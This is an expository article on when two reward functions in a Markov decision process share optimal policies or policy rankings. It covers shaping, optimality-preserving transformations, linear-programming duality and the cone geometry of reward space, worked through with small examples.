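To produce another reward with the same ranking of policies, one chooses a positive number, a potential and a redistribution. The formulas use the discount and the transition function but not the optimal values or actions, so one doesn't have to solve the MDP first. Checking whether two given rewards are equivalent doesn't require solving the MDP either. One computes the value function of the same fixed policy under each reward by solving a system of linear equations, then compares two directions.

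These transformations also preserve the ranking for every starting reward. In the stay-or-switch problem, for example, adding (−1, −2, 0, 1) to any reward preserves the ranking. A change that preserves only the optimal policies may not do so for every starting reward. In the one-state problem, adding 1 to the reward for action 2 turns (3, 1, 0) into (3, 2, 0), and action 1 remains the only optimal action. The same addition turns (3, 2.5, 0) into (3, 3.5, 0), which makes action 2 the only optimal action.

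### Why randomised policies matter

The rewards (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) rank deterministic policies the same way, with action 1 first, action 2 second and action 3 last, but their rankings differ once stochastic policies are included. A policy that chooses between actions 1 and 3 with equal probability at each step earns 1.5 per step on average under either reward. Always taking action 2 is worse than this policy under (3, 1, 0), where it earns 1 per step, but better under (3, 2, 0), where it earns 2.

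The same thing happens in utility theory. If someone prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, we still can't tell whether they would swap a pear for a coin toss between an apple and a plum. Two utility functions on a finite set of outcomes rank all lotteries alike exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. In the one-state problem, a policy that chooses its action with fixed probabilities is such a lottery, and the theorem reduces to this classical result. With more states, the potential adds a separate constant for each state. Skalse cautions that in general this is only an analogy, because there are lotteries over runs that no policy in the MDP can produce.

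Without randomised policies, the theorem would be false. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a small change to the reward usually leaves their order unchanged. Three actions allow only 13 rankings, counting ties, so the infinitely many classes of the one-state problem would merge into 13. In the stay-or-switch problem, there are six pairs of deterministic policies, and each pair ties along one line through the origin of the (u, v) plane. The six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors separated by 12 rays, which together with the origin give 25 rankings. The reward (0, 3, 0, −1) is inside one of these sectors. Changing the penalty for switching from state 2 to any value strictly between 0 and 1.5 keeps the ranking of the four deterministic policies the same, but no two of those penalties give the same ranking of all policies.

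## The exact condition for sharing optimal policies

Scaling, redistribution and shaping don't produce every reward that has the same optimal policies as the original. There is an exact condition for two rewards to share optimal policies, but it has to refer to the optimal actions.

Skalse and colleagues give it under the name *optimality-preserving transformation*. A reward R₂ results from R₁ by such a transformation if there is a function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, such that

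E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is in O₁(s), the optimal action set under R₁. The expectation is over the next state S'.

Think of Ψ(s) as a proposed value for state s. The left-hand side is then the worth of action a, which is its expected reward plus the expected discounted value that Ψ assigns to the next state. This worth must equal Ψ(s) for every action that is optimal under R₁ and be less than Ψ(s) for every other action.

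Under the stay-or-switch reward (0, 3, 0, −1), switching is the only optimal action in both states. Removing the penalty for switching from state 2 gives the reward (0, 3, 0, 0), which has the same optimal policies. To show this, let Ψ(1) = 4 and Ψ(2) = 2. Switching is worth 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 in state 1 and 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 in state 2, which matches Ψ. Staying is worth less, 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so the condition holds.

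### Why the condition is exact

Two rewards in a fixed MDP have the same optimal action sets if and only if they satisfy this condition. The proof by Skalse and colleagues uses only the Bellman optimality equation and the fact that it has a single solution.

Suppose first that some Ψ satisfies the condition. O₁(s) is never empty, so in every state at least one action is worth exactly Ψ(s) and none is worth more. Therefore

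Ψ(s) = max_a E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')].

This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂. Its only solution is the optimal value function V₂*, so Ψ must be V₂*. The worth of an action is then Q₂*(s,a), and by the equality clause, Q₂*(s,a) = V₂*(s) exactly when a is in O₁(s). O₂(s) is by definition the set of actions that satisfy this equality, so O₁(s) = O₂(s).

Now suppose that O₁(s) = O₂(s) in every state, and take Ψ = V₂*. By the Bellman equation, no action is worth more than V₂*(s) under R₂, and the actions worth exactly that much are those in O₂(s), which is O₁(s). So the condition holds. (In the published proof, one inequality in this direction lacks the prime that should mark the value function as that of the new reward.)

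The inequality alone constrains the reward very little. If Ψ = 100 in both states of the stay-or-switch problem, every action is worth about 50, so any reward of moderate size satisfies the inequality. The inequality guarantees only that Ψ is at least as large as V₂*. Also requiring equality for at least one action in each state makes Ψ equal to V₂*.

One can also loosen the equality clause in two ways. If equality holds for all actions in O₁(s) and possibly for others, then every policy that is optimal under R₁ is optimal under R₂, but R₂ may have other optimal policies too. If equality holds for at least one action in each state and never for an action outside O₁(s), then every policy that is optimal under R₂ is also optimal under R₁, so R₂ is a safe substitute for R₁.

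### Building every equivalent reward

The condition becomes a recipe once we give the difference between its two sides a name. That difference is V₂*(s) − Q₂*(s,a), the gap of the action under R₂. Solving for the expected reward gives

r₂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')] − δ(s,a).

We can construct a reward with the same optimal policies as R₁ by choosing any number Ψ(s) for each state, setting δ(s,a) to zero for the actions in O₁(s) and to any positive numbers for the rest, and computing r₂ from the formula. By the proof above, Ψ is then the optimal value function of r₂, and the δ(s,a) are its gaps. Every equivalent expected reward comes from exactly one choice of Ψ and δ, because a reward has only one optimal value function and one set of gaps. If the reward may depend on the next state, R₂(s,a,s') can be any function whose average over next states is r₂(s,a), which is the freedom S'-redistribution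 allows.

In the stay-or-switch problem, we again assume that switching is the only optimal action in each state. We set Ψ(1) = 4 and Ψ(2) = 10, and we set the gap for staying to 1 in state 1 and 6 in state 2.

| Action | Ψ(s) | Discounted Ψ of the next state | Gap | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch from 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
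| Switch from 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The reward (1, −1, −1, 8) looks quite unlike (0, 3, 0, −1). It gives the agent 1 for staying in state 1 and −1 for leaving, and its largest reward is for leaving state 2 instead of state 1. Always switching is still optimal, though. It gives a return of −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 from state 1 and 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10 from state 2, and staying for one step first would lower these to 3 and 4.

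When runs start in either state with equal probability, "switch from 1, stay in 2" ranks second under the old reward, with a return of 3/2, and "stay in 1, switch from 2" ranks last, with −1/2. Under the new reward their returns are −2 and 11/2, so they swap ranks. Always staying has a return of 0 and ranks third under both rewards. The optimal policy is the same, but an agent that falls short of it could learn very different behaviour from the two rewards.

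Lowering the reward of a suboptimal action by any amount keeps the reward function in the same class, and so does raising it by less than the action's gap. Neither change affects V*, because an optimal agent never takes the action. Under (0, 3, 0, −1), staying in state 1 has a gap of 5/3, so its reward can be anything below 5/3. At exactly 5/3 staying ties with switching, and above that it is better. Changing the reward of an optimal action is more complicated because it alters Ψ, which may alter the gaps in every state from which the agent can reach that action.

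### What the construction has to do with shaping

The part of the formula that involves Ψ is a shaping term with potential −Ψ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) gives the same interpretation for a matrix version of the formula. The construction therefore gives every optimal action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of minus its gap, then applies any potential shaping.

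Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, run these stages backwards to solve decision problems. They call an MDP *normal* if its optimal values are all zero. In a normal MDP, the agent can act optimally without planning by taking an action with a reward of 0 in each state. Their algorithms keep shaping the reward until it is close to this form. The normal form of (0, 3, 0, −1) is (−5/3, 0, −1/3, 0), and the normal form of (1, −1, −1, 8) is (−1, 0, −6, 0).

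Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) prove in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* that shaping can turn each reward into exactly one normal reward, and that a reward is normal if and only if the largest reward in every state is 0. They conclude that each reward corresponds to exactly one pair of a normal reward and an optimal value function. This is the correspondence between r₂ and (δ, Ψ), with the sign of δ reversed.

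Scaling multiplies the list of gaps in the normal form by a positive number, and shaping leaves it unchanged. So if the agent can reach every state, two rewards are ordering equivalent exactly when one list is a positive multiple of the other. They are optimality equivalent exactly when the two lists have zeros in the same places. In the stay-or-switch example, the gaps for staying are 5/3 and 1/3 under the first reward and 1 and 6 under the second. All four are positive, so the rewards are optimality equivalent, but the ratios are 5 to 1 and 1 to 6, so they are not ordering equivalent.

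A similar construction appeared earlier in research on inferring rewards from behaviour. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) restates a lemma, published by Metelli and colleagues in 2021, that gives all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The formula is the same, except that the gaps, the numbers subtracted for actions the policy doesn't take, may be zero as well as positive, so some of those actions may also be optimal. If all the gaps and all the values are zero, the formula gives the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Requiring strictly positive gaps rules this out. The earlier reward of 0 for chosen actions and −1 for all others, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) also uses, is the simplest instance of the construction, with Ψ = 0 and gaps of 1.

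### The same condition in linear programming

Linear programming means maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Finding an optimal policy is a linear programming problem in which we maximise the return Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a) over all non-negative lists x(s,a) that satisfy the bookkeeping rules.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual is to choose a number V(s) for each state so as to minimise Σ μ(s)V(s), subject to

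V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[V(S')] for every s and a.

This is the inequality from the definition, with V in place of Ψ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this program back to Manne in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963. It adds that V* is the solution whatever weights replace μ, as long as they are all positive. (The survey calls the program over values the primal and the one over occupancies the dual. Either can come first.)

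The bookkeeping rules connect the two programs. As in the proof about trivial rewards, multiply each rule by V(s) and add them up, then subtract the return from both sides:

Σ_s μ(s)V(s) − Σ_{s,a} x(s,a)·r(s,a) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · [V(s) − γE[V(S')] − r(s,a)]

The bracket is the *slack* of the inequality for s and a, the amount by which its left-hand side exceeds its right-hand side. Occupancies and slacks are never negative, so no policy's return can exceed Σ μ(s)V(s). The return equals this bound exactly when x(s,a) is positive only where the slack is zero, and then both x and V are optimal. This condition is called *complementary slackness*. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) shows that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, an occupancy measure is optimal if and only if it is positive only on Bellman-optimal actions.

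Complementary slackness allows an action's occupancy and slack to both be zero. Suppose the penalty for switching from state 2 is 1.5, so that V*(1) = 3 and V*(2) = 0. The policy that always switches is optimal and never stays in state 2, so the action "stay in 2" has zero occupancy. Its slack is also zero, because staying there is optimal too. *Strict* complementary slackness requires exactly one of the two numbers to be positive for every state and action.

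The equality clause in the definition is the strict version of complementary slackness. Suppose every state has positive start probability, and let x be the occupancy measure of a maximally supportive optimal policy for R₁, so that x(s,a) is positive exactly for the actions in O₁(s). The clause requires the slack of Ψ under R₂ to be zero for exactly those actions. So R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if x and some Ψ are a strictly complementary pair in the two linear programs for R₂.

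Without the assumption about start probabilities, the linear-programming version can single out the wrong values. In the earlier example, every run starts in state 1 and only staying there earns a reward, so V*(1) = 8 and V*(2) = 4. V(2) has no weight in the dual objective, so any V(2) from 4 to 16 solves the dual. With V(2) = 10, all three actions that the agent never takes have positive slack, so the primal-dual pair is strictly complementary. With the true value of 4, the pair is not strictly complementary, because switching from state 2 has zero slack and zero occupancy. The definition excludes V(2) = 10 because it requires equality for some action in every state.

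Mustafin and colleagues represent the dual program geometrically by plotting each action as a point. The point's height is the action's reward, and its horizontal position depends on the action's state and transition probabilities. Each choice of Ψ defines a flat, usually tilted surface whose height at an action's horizontal position is Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')]. Solving the MDP means finding such a surface with no action above it and at least one action from every state on it. The vertical distance from an action up to this surface is the action's gap. Changing the reward moves the points up or down, and two rewards are optimality equivalent when the same actions lie on the surface that solves the MDP for each reward.

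### What is unsatisfying about the condition

In February 2025 Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the theorem, called the known conditions for two rewards to share their optimal policies in a given environment "very messy". Skalse listed finding succinct conditions as an open problem, partly because they might lead to less demanding ways to measure how far apart two rewards are.

The definition fits on two lines, but it is "messy" because it depends on O₁(s), the set of optimal actions under R₁ in state s. Shaping a reward only requires choosing a potential and adding the shaping term, whereas applying an optimality-preserving transformation requires finding the optimal actions of R₁ first. That means solving the MDP, which was probably the reason for having a reward in the first place.

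The condition is also close to a restatement of what it characterises. Ψ has to be V₂*, and once we substitute V₂* for it, the inequality holds for every reward. The only remaining requirement is that an action is optimal under R₂ exactly when it is optimal under R₁. The mathematical content of the theorem is that the condition does not need to specify that Ψ is the optimal value function, because no other function satisfies the condition.

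The condition also doesn't describe a transformation in the ordinary sense. Shaping modifies R₁ but keeps most of what was in it, while the formula for r₂ keeps only the list of R₁'s optimal actions. Skalse and colleagues give a more general form of the definition that doesn't use R₁ at all, only an arbitrary non-empty set of actions for each state.

Describing the relation as a set of transformations adds little, because any equivalence relation can be described this way, by taking all functions that send each reward to an equivalent one. Skalse defines the set of optimality-preserving transformations in this way and points out that a transformation may treat different rewards differently. The same is formally true of the sets for scaling and shaping, where a function may use different potentials for different rewards. But with those sets, one can also fix a potential in advance and use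 it for all rewards. A later section discusses whether any comparably simple family could generate the optimality classes.

It is possible to get rid of Ψ, and the result shows where the mess comes from. If switching is to be the only optimal action in both states of the stay-or-switch problem, the two equalities determine Ψ. Substituting it into the two inequalities gives

stay₁ < (2/3)·switch₁ + (1/3)·switch₂ and stay₂ < (1/3)·switch₁ + (2/3)·switch₂,

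where the four terms are the rewards for the four actions. This is as succinct as one could wish, and it involves only the rewards. Unfortunately it describes only one of the nine classes. The other eight have conditions of their own, and one has to know the optimal actions of R₁ to pick the right set. One could avoid that by demanding that R₂ satisfy each of the nine sets of conditions exactly when R₁ does. But an MDP with four states and three actions already has 2,401 classes, and the coefficients for each come from inverting a matrix that depends on which actions are supposed to be optimal.

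The construction is still useful because anyone who has solved R₁ can use it to generate as many equivalent rewards as they like, and will know the optimal values and gaps of each without solving it.

### Checking equivalence is easy

Checking whether two given rewards have the same optimal policies is easy. One can solve the MDP under each reward, list the optimal actions in every state, and compare the lists. Linear programming can solve each MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

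For a fixed discount, *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002) gives an even stronger guarantee. Its algorithm is *strongly* polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the size of the problem but not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* proves the same for two much older methods: policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to better actions, and the simplex method with Dantzig's original rule for choosing each step. *The Simplex Method is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* shows that the simplex method is strongly polynomial for any discount if the result of every action is certain, as in the stay-or-switch problem.

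The definition halves this work because only R₁ needs solving. Choosing one action from O₁(s) in each state gives a policy, and its value function under R₂ can be found by solving one system of linear equations. If the rewards are equivalent, this value function must be Ψ, so no other candidate needs testing. For example, the reward (0, 3, 1, −1) differs from the original stay-or-switch reward only in paying 1 for staying in state 2. Always switching still has a value of 10/3 in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2. But staying in state 2 is now worth 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 4/3, which is more than 2/3, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

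Testing whether a given set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones also takes polynomial time. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this as a 2020 conjecture, which Abel and colleagues have since proved in a more general form.

These tests need exact arithmetic. Many practical algorithms only approximate the optimal values, so they can't distinguish a gap of zero from a very small one. The gap for staying in state 2 is zero when the penalty for switching is 1.5, but positive and less than 0.0001 when the penalty is 1.4999. An algorithm whose error is larger than this gap could put the two rewards in the same class or in different ones, depending on how it rounds.

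## The cones that make up reward space

Each class of optimality-equivalent rewards is a convex cone, so it has no holes, dents or separate pieces. The classes don't overlap, and together they fill the space of expected rewards.

### Why each class is one convex cone

Suppose that r₁ and r₂ have the same optimal action set O(s) in every state, and let V₁ and V₂ be their optimal value functions. We try V₁ + V₂ as the value function for the reward r₁ + r₂. Action a in state s is then worth

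r₁(s,a) + r₂(s,a) + γE[V₁(S') + V₂(S')] = Q₁*(s,a) + Q₂*(s,a).

Q₁*(s, a) is at most V₁(s) and Q₂*(s, a) is at most V₂(s), with equality in each case exactly when a is in O(s). Their sum is therefore at most V₁(s) + V₂(s), with equality exactly when a is in O(s). Since O(s) is never empty, V₁ + V₂ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for r₁ + r₂, which has only one solution. The optimal actions for r₁ + r₂ are therefore those in O(s). Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its optimal actions either, so the class is a convex cone.

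Adding two rewards with the same optimal policies also adds their optimal values and gaps. The stay-or-switch rewards (0, 3, 0, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 8) both make always switching the only optimal policy, and their sum is (1, 2, −1, 7). Its optimal values are 10/3 + 4 = 22/3 in state 1 and 2/3 + 10 = 32/3 in state 2. The gaps for staying are 5/3 + 1 = 8/3 and 1/3 + 6 = 19/3, so always switching is again the only optimal policy. If two designers propose different rewards with the same optimal policies, they can therefore average the rewards without changing those policies.

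The same argument works when O₁(s) and O₂(s) are not equal, as long as they overlap in every state. The optimal actions of r₁ + r₂ are then exactly the ones in both sets. If the sets don't overlap in some state, an action can be optimal for r₁ + r₂ but not for either reward alone. In the one-state problem, (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) add up to (3, 4, 3), so action 2 is the only optimal action for the sum.

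An optimality class is always a single convex cone. It is also a union of ordering classes, each of which is itself a convex cone, but calling it a "union of cones" is less precise because such a union could consist of several separate cones.

Because each class is convex, a straight line from one reward to another never returns to a class it has left, though the optimal policies may change several times along the way. Karwowski and colleagues, for example, test agents on the rewards along such a line, given by (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁ with t going from 0 to 1.

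### How many classes there are, and how large they are

In |A|^|S| of the (2^|A| − 1)^|S| classes, every state has a single optimal action. These classes are open, meaning that a small enough change to a reward keeps it in the same class. This is because every suboptimal action has a positive gap, and a small change to the reward changes the gaps only a little.

The construction from Ψ and δ gives the dimension of every class. One can choose the |S| values of Ψ freely, along with a positive gap for each state-action pair that isn't optimal. The reward depends linearly on these numbers, and different choices give different rewards. The dimension of the class is therefore

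|S| + the number of non-optimal state-action pairs.

If every state has only one optimal action, the cone has dimension |S| + |S|(|A| − 1) = |S||A|, the same as the whole space. Each extra optimal action lowers the dimension by one, down to |S| for the trivial rewards, which make every action optimal.

| Problem | All classes | Full-dimensional classes | Dimension of the space | Dimension of the trivial class |
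| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state, three actions | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stay-or-switch | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Four states, three actions | 2,401 | 81 | 12 | 4 |

(If the reward may also depend on the landing state, S'-redistribution adds |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions to every class, and the number of classes stays the same.)

In the one-state problem, the ordering classes are arranged like the pages of a book, with the trivial rewards as its spine. An optimality class with a single best action is a wedge of adjacent pages. The three wedges fill the book except for the spine and the three single pages between wedges, where two actions tie for best.

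A wall between two full-dimensional classes consists of the rewards for which one state has two optimal actions and every other state has only one. Crossing the wall changes the optimal action in that state from one of the two to the other, and changes nothing in the other states. With four states and three actions, each of the 81 full-dimensional classes has eight walls, one for each suboptimal state-action pair. Each wall borders two classes, so there are 81 × 8 / 2 = 324 walls.

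The walls and all the smaller classes together have no volume, so a reward drawn from a continuous distribution over the whole space has a tie with probability zero. But hand-written rewards often have ties. For example, a robot that gets 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere may have a dozen equally short routes to the goal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) splits the space into rewards with a unique optimal policy and rewards with several, although it defines optimality from a fixed start state.

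### Faces of the occupancy polytope and their normal cones

If every state has positive start probability, as we assume for now, each face of the occupancy polytope corresponds to one class of rewards. The optimal occupancy measures for a reward always form a face, which consists of all occupancy measures with x(s,a) = 0 for every action a outside O(s). So each choice of optimal action sets gives one face.

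The set of rewards under which every point of a face F is optimal is called the *normal cone* of F, a standard geometric term that Hidajat (2026) uses in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*. All points of F have the same return under such a reward, so the reward is perpendicular ("normal") to F. Points outside F may also be optimal. The rewards that make exactly the points of F optimal are those in the relative interior of the normal cone, which is the cone without its boundary, and they form one optimality class. The normal cones together are called the *normal fan*. Hidajat works with losses to minimise and a fixed number of steps, but the geometry is the same.

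Higher-dimensional faces have lower-dimensional cones. If O(s) is the set of optimal actions in state s, the face has dimension Σ_s (|O(s)| − 1), and the dimensions of the face and its cone always add up to |S||A|. A corner of the polytope corresponds to a full-dimensional cone, an edge to a wall, and the whole polytope to the trivial rewards.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that, under an additional assumption, the polytope's faces correspond one to one to those of the set of policies and have the same dimensions, even if the polytope is lopsided. In a discounted problem, it is enough that every state has a positive start probability. For one state with three actions, the set of policies is a triangle, which has seven faces: three corners, three edges and the triangle itself. With several states, the set is a product of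 such shapes, one for each state. *Algebraic optimization of sequential decision problems* (2022) shows an example whose three-dimensional polytope has the face structure of a cube. A cube has 27 faces (8 corners, 12 edges, 6 sides and the cube itself), which matches the count of (2² − 1)³ classes for three states and two actions.

If some policies never visit some states, several faces may merge. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, the polytope has as many corners as there are deterministic policies if the process is what the paper calls regular. In other processes, some policies have identical occupancy measures and so share a corner. When all runs start in state 1, a triangle replaces the stay-or-switch kite. The triangle has only seven faces, although there are still nine optimality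 classes.

### A map of the stay-or-switch problem

The plane of rewards (0, u, 0, v), which remains once shaping has brought both staying rewards to zero, also serves as a map of the optimality classes. Its coordinates are

u = switch₁ + stay₂ − 2·stay₁ and v = switch₂ + stay₁ − 2·stay₂.

On this map, the nine classes are four sectors, the four rays between them and the origin.

Staying forever is worth 0 in either state, so always staying is the only optimal policy when u and v are both negative. If u is positive, the agent should switch from state 1. It should also switch from state 2 if the round trip from there has positive value. The agent gets v for switching to state 1 and u one step later for switching back, so the trip is worth v + u/2, which is positive when u + 2v is positive. The same reasoning with the states swapped gives the other boundary.

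| Only optimal policy | Conditions | Rays on either side | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stay | u < 0 and v < 0 | (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 90° |
| Switch from 1, stay in 2 | u > 0 and u + 2v < 0 | (0, −1) and (2, −1) | about 63° |
| Always switch | u + 2v > 0 and 2u + v > 0 | (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | about 143° |
| Stay in 1, switch from 2 | v > 0 and 2u + v < 0 | (−1, 2) and (−1, 0) | about 63° |

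On each ray, staying and switching are equally good in one state. On the ray through (2, −1), for example, an optimal policy must switch from state 1 but may stay or switch in state 2.

The reward (0, 3, 0, −1) is at (3, −1), inside the sector for always switching. Raising the penalty for switching from state 2 moves the point straight down. It reaches the ray through (2, −1) at a penalty of 1.5, then enters the sector for switching from state 1 and staying in state 2. The reward (1, −1, −1, 8) is at (−4, 11), far from (3, −1) but in the same sector.

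Each ray is perpendicular to an edge of the kite of occupancy measures, and each sector corresponds to a corner. The angles of a sector and its corner add up to 180°. Always switching has the widest sector because its corner, at (1, 1), is the sharpest, with an angle of about 37°.

The map changes with the discount factor γ. Shaping can still bring both staying rewards to zero, and the round trip from state 2 is then worth v + γu. The rays (−1, 0) and (0, −1) stay fixed, but the other two point along (1, −γ) and (−γ, 1). When γ is close to 0, the agent hardly looks ahead, and each of the four sectors is close to a quarter of the plane. As γ approaches 1, the sector for always switching widens towards a half-plane, because always switching is then optimal whenever the rewards for a full round trip add up to more than zero. The reward (0, 3, 0, −1) stays at (3, −1) for every γ, but the boundary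 passes through that point at γ = 1/3, so the agent should stay in state 2 if γ is below 1/3 and switch if it is above.

The angles depend on the choice of coordinates, so one shouldn't read too much into them. Suppose we instead use shaping to bring the *switching* rewards to zero and plot the remaining penalties for staying, which are (2u + v)/3 in state 1 and (u + 2v)/3 in state 2. On this map, always switching has an angle of exactly 90°, and always staying shrinks to about 37°. Neither map's angles give the probability that a random reward falls into a sector. If we draw the four original rewards independently from the same normal distribution, always switching is the only optimal policy 29.6% of the time, always staying 13.4%, and each of the two mixed policies 28.5%. The sectors' order around the origin and their convexity are the same on both maps.

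### When an optimality class is also an ordering class

Each sector of the map contains infinitely many rays, and each ray is a separate ordering class. Having the same optimal policies is equivalent to ranking all policies the same way only when there is one state and two actions, which Skalse proves by counting classes. In every other case with at least two actions, there are uncountably many ordering classes but only finitely many optimality classes, so some optimality class must contain two rewards that rank the policies differently.

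We can identify the classes in question by comparing gaps. We assume that the agent can reach every state, so two rewards in the same optimality class are ordering equivalent exactly when their gaps are proportional. If the class has no suboptimal actions, all the gaps are zero, and all its rewards are ordering equivalent. The same is true if it has just one suboptimal state-action pair, because any two positive gaps are proportional. If it has two or more such pairs, some rewards in the class have gaps in the ratio 1 to 1 and others in the ratio 1 to 2, and these rank the policies differently.

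An optimality class therefore coincides with an ordering class exactly when it has at most one non-optimal state-action pair. There are 1 + |S||A| such classes: the class of trivial rewards and one class for each possible non-optimal pair. In the stay-or-switch problem, they are the origin and the four rays, which make up five of the nine classes. In the one-state problem, they are four of the seven classes. Skalse gives the example in which actions 1 and 2 are optimal and action 3 isn't. This determines the ranking of all policies, because a policy is better the less it uses action 3.

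Skalse calls such cases marginal, which fits the count for four states and three actions, where only 13 of the 2,401 classes qualify. All classes qualify only if the largest possible number of non-optimal state-action pairs, |S|(|A| − 1), is at most 1. This happens only when there is a single action, or one state with two actions.

### Rewards that make one given policy optimal

We get a union of several classes when we group rewards by a condition other than having exactly the same optimal policies. The most important example is the *feasible reward set* of a policy, which contains all rewards under which that policy is optimal, whether or not other policies are optimal too.

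Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised this set. A deterministic policy π is optimal exactly when no single deviation from it pays:

r(s,a) + γE[V^π(S')] ≤ V^π(s) for every state s and action a.

Here V^π is the value function of π, not the optimal value function, and for a fixed policy it depends linearly on the reward. If T_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, and r_π lists the rewards for the actions that π takes, then V^π = (I − γT_π)⁻¹r_π. So each condition is a linear inequality in the reward. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, write out the inequalities in this form. In the stay-or-switch problem, the inequalities for always switching are the two found earlier for the class where it is the *only* optimal policy, with "<" relaxed to "≤". This adds the boundary, so the feasible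 reward set is the sector for always switching together with its two rays and the origin.

The feasible reward set of a deterministic policy is the union of all classes whose optimal action sets contain the policy's actions. This union contains 2^((|A|−1)|S|) classes, or 256 for four states and three actions. It is a closed convex cone because linear inequalities define it. A randomised policy has a smaller feasible set because every action it takes with positive probability must be optimal. If it takes all actions with positive probability in every state, its feasible set contains only the trivial rewards.

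Ng and Russell treated rewards that depend only on the state. The immediate reward is then the same for every action and cancels from both sides. Songhwai Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the form that remains, in which the policy's action must lead to at least as high an expected next value as any other action:

T_π V^π ≥ T_a V^π for every action a.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can rule out most of the classes. For always switching to be optimal, the inequalities require V(2) ≥ V(1) in state 1 and V(1) ≥ V(2) in state 2. The two values must then be equal, so the two rewards are equal and every policy is optimal. On the map, state-only rewards form the line u + v = 0, which meets only the origin and the two sectors in which the agent goes to one particular state and stays there.

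Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the feasible reward set as the normal cone of the polytope at the policy's occupancy measure. They then keep only rewards whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, which turns the cone into a bounded set. Every equivalence class still has a member in this set, because adding a constant and rescaling can bring any reward into that form. The set also still contains the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. A reward in the relative interior of the normal cone makes only the smallest face containing the policy's occupancy measure optimal, and a policy that visits every state is then maximally supportive. A reward on the boundary may make a larger face optimal.

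### Other unions, convex and not

Judging policies from a start state also joins classes. If every run of the stay-or-switch problem starts in state 1 and staying there is better than ever leaving, an optimal agent never reaches state 2, so what it would do there doesn't matter. The rewards for which this holds form one class, made up of two sectors, "always stay" and "stay in 1, switch from 2", and the ray through (−1, 0) between them.

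The earlier pair of rewards, which both give 4 for staying in state 1, illustrates this. The one that gives 0 for staying in state 2 is at (−8, 4), on one side of the ray, and the one that gives 3 is at (−5, −2), on the other side. Changing that value to 2 puts the reward at (−6, 0), on the ray. In all three cases, an agent that starts in state 1 should never leave.

The union of the two sectors and the ray is also convex. It is the set where u < 0 and 2u + v < 0, and it spans an angle of about 153°. It is the relative interior of a normal cone of the triangle that replaces the kite when runs start in state 1. The earlier result of Skalse and colleagues about runs from a maximally supportive optimal policy describes such sets in general. If the policy never visits k states, its runs are consistent with (2^|A| − 1)^k classes, which is three in this example.

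A union of classes can also fail to be convex. In the one-state problem, the rewards that share at least one optimal policy with (1, 1, 0) are those under which action 1 or action 2 is optimal, possibly tied with action 3. This set is made up of six of the seven classes. It contains (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1, 2), under which action 3 is the only optimal action. The set is the union of two convex sets, the feasible reward sets of the policies "always take action 1" and "always take action 2".

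The sum of two safe substitutes for a reward can be unsafe. Under (10, 0, 9) the only optimal action is 1, and under (0, 10, 9) it is 2, so an agent could optimise either in place of (1, 1, 0) without loss. Their sum, (10, 10, 18), makes action 3 the only optimal action. An average of safe substitutes may therefore be unsafe unless they all share an optimal action in every state.

| Requirement on r, compared with r₁ | Optimal action sets | Always convex? |
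| --- | --- | --- |
| Has exactly the same optimal policies | O(s) = O₁(s) | Yes |
| Keeps every optimal policy of r₁ optimal | O(s) contains O₁(s) | Yes |
| Has only optimal policies that are also optimal for r₁ | O₁(s) contains O(s) | No |
| Shares at least one optimal policy with r₁ | O(s) and O₁(s) overlap | No |

### Exploring the cones one wall at a time

Oh and Kim use this partition to plan when the reward is uncertain. They assume that the true reward lies in a bounded convex set of candidates and look for the policy that minimizes worst-case regret, which is the most the policy could lose compared with the best policy for the true reward. This problem is NP-hard. One way to solve it starts by listing every policy that is uniquely optimal for some candidate, which means finding every full-dimensional cone whose interior contains a candidate.

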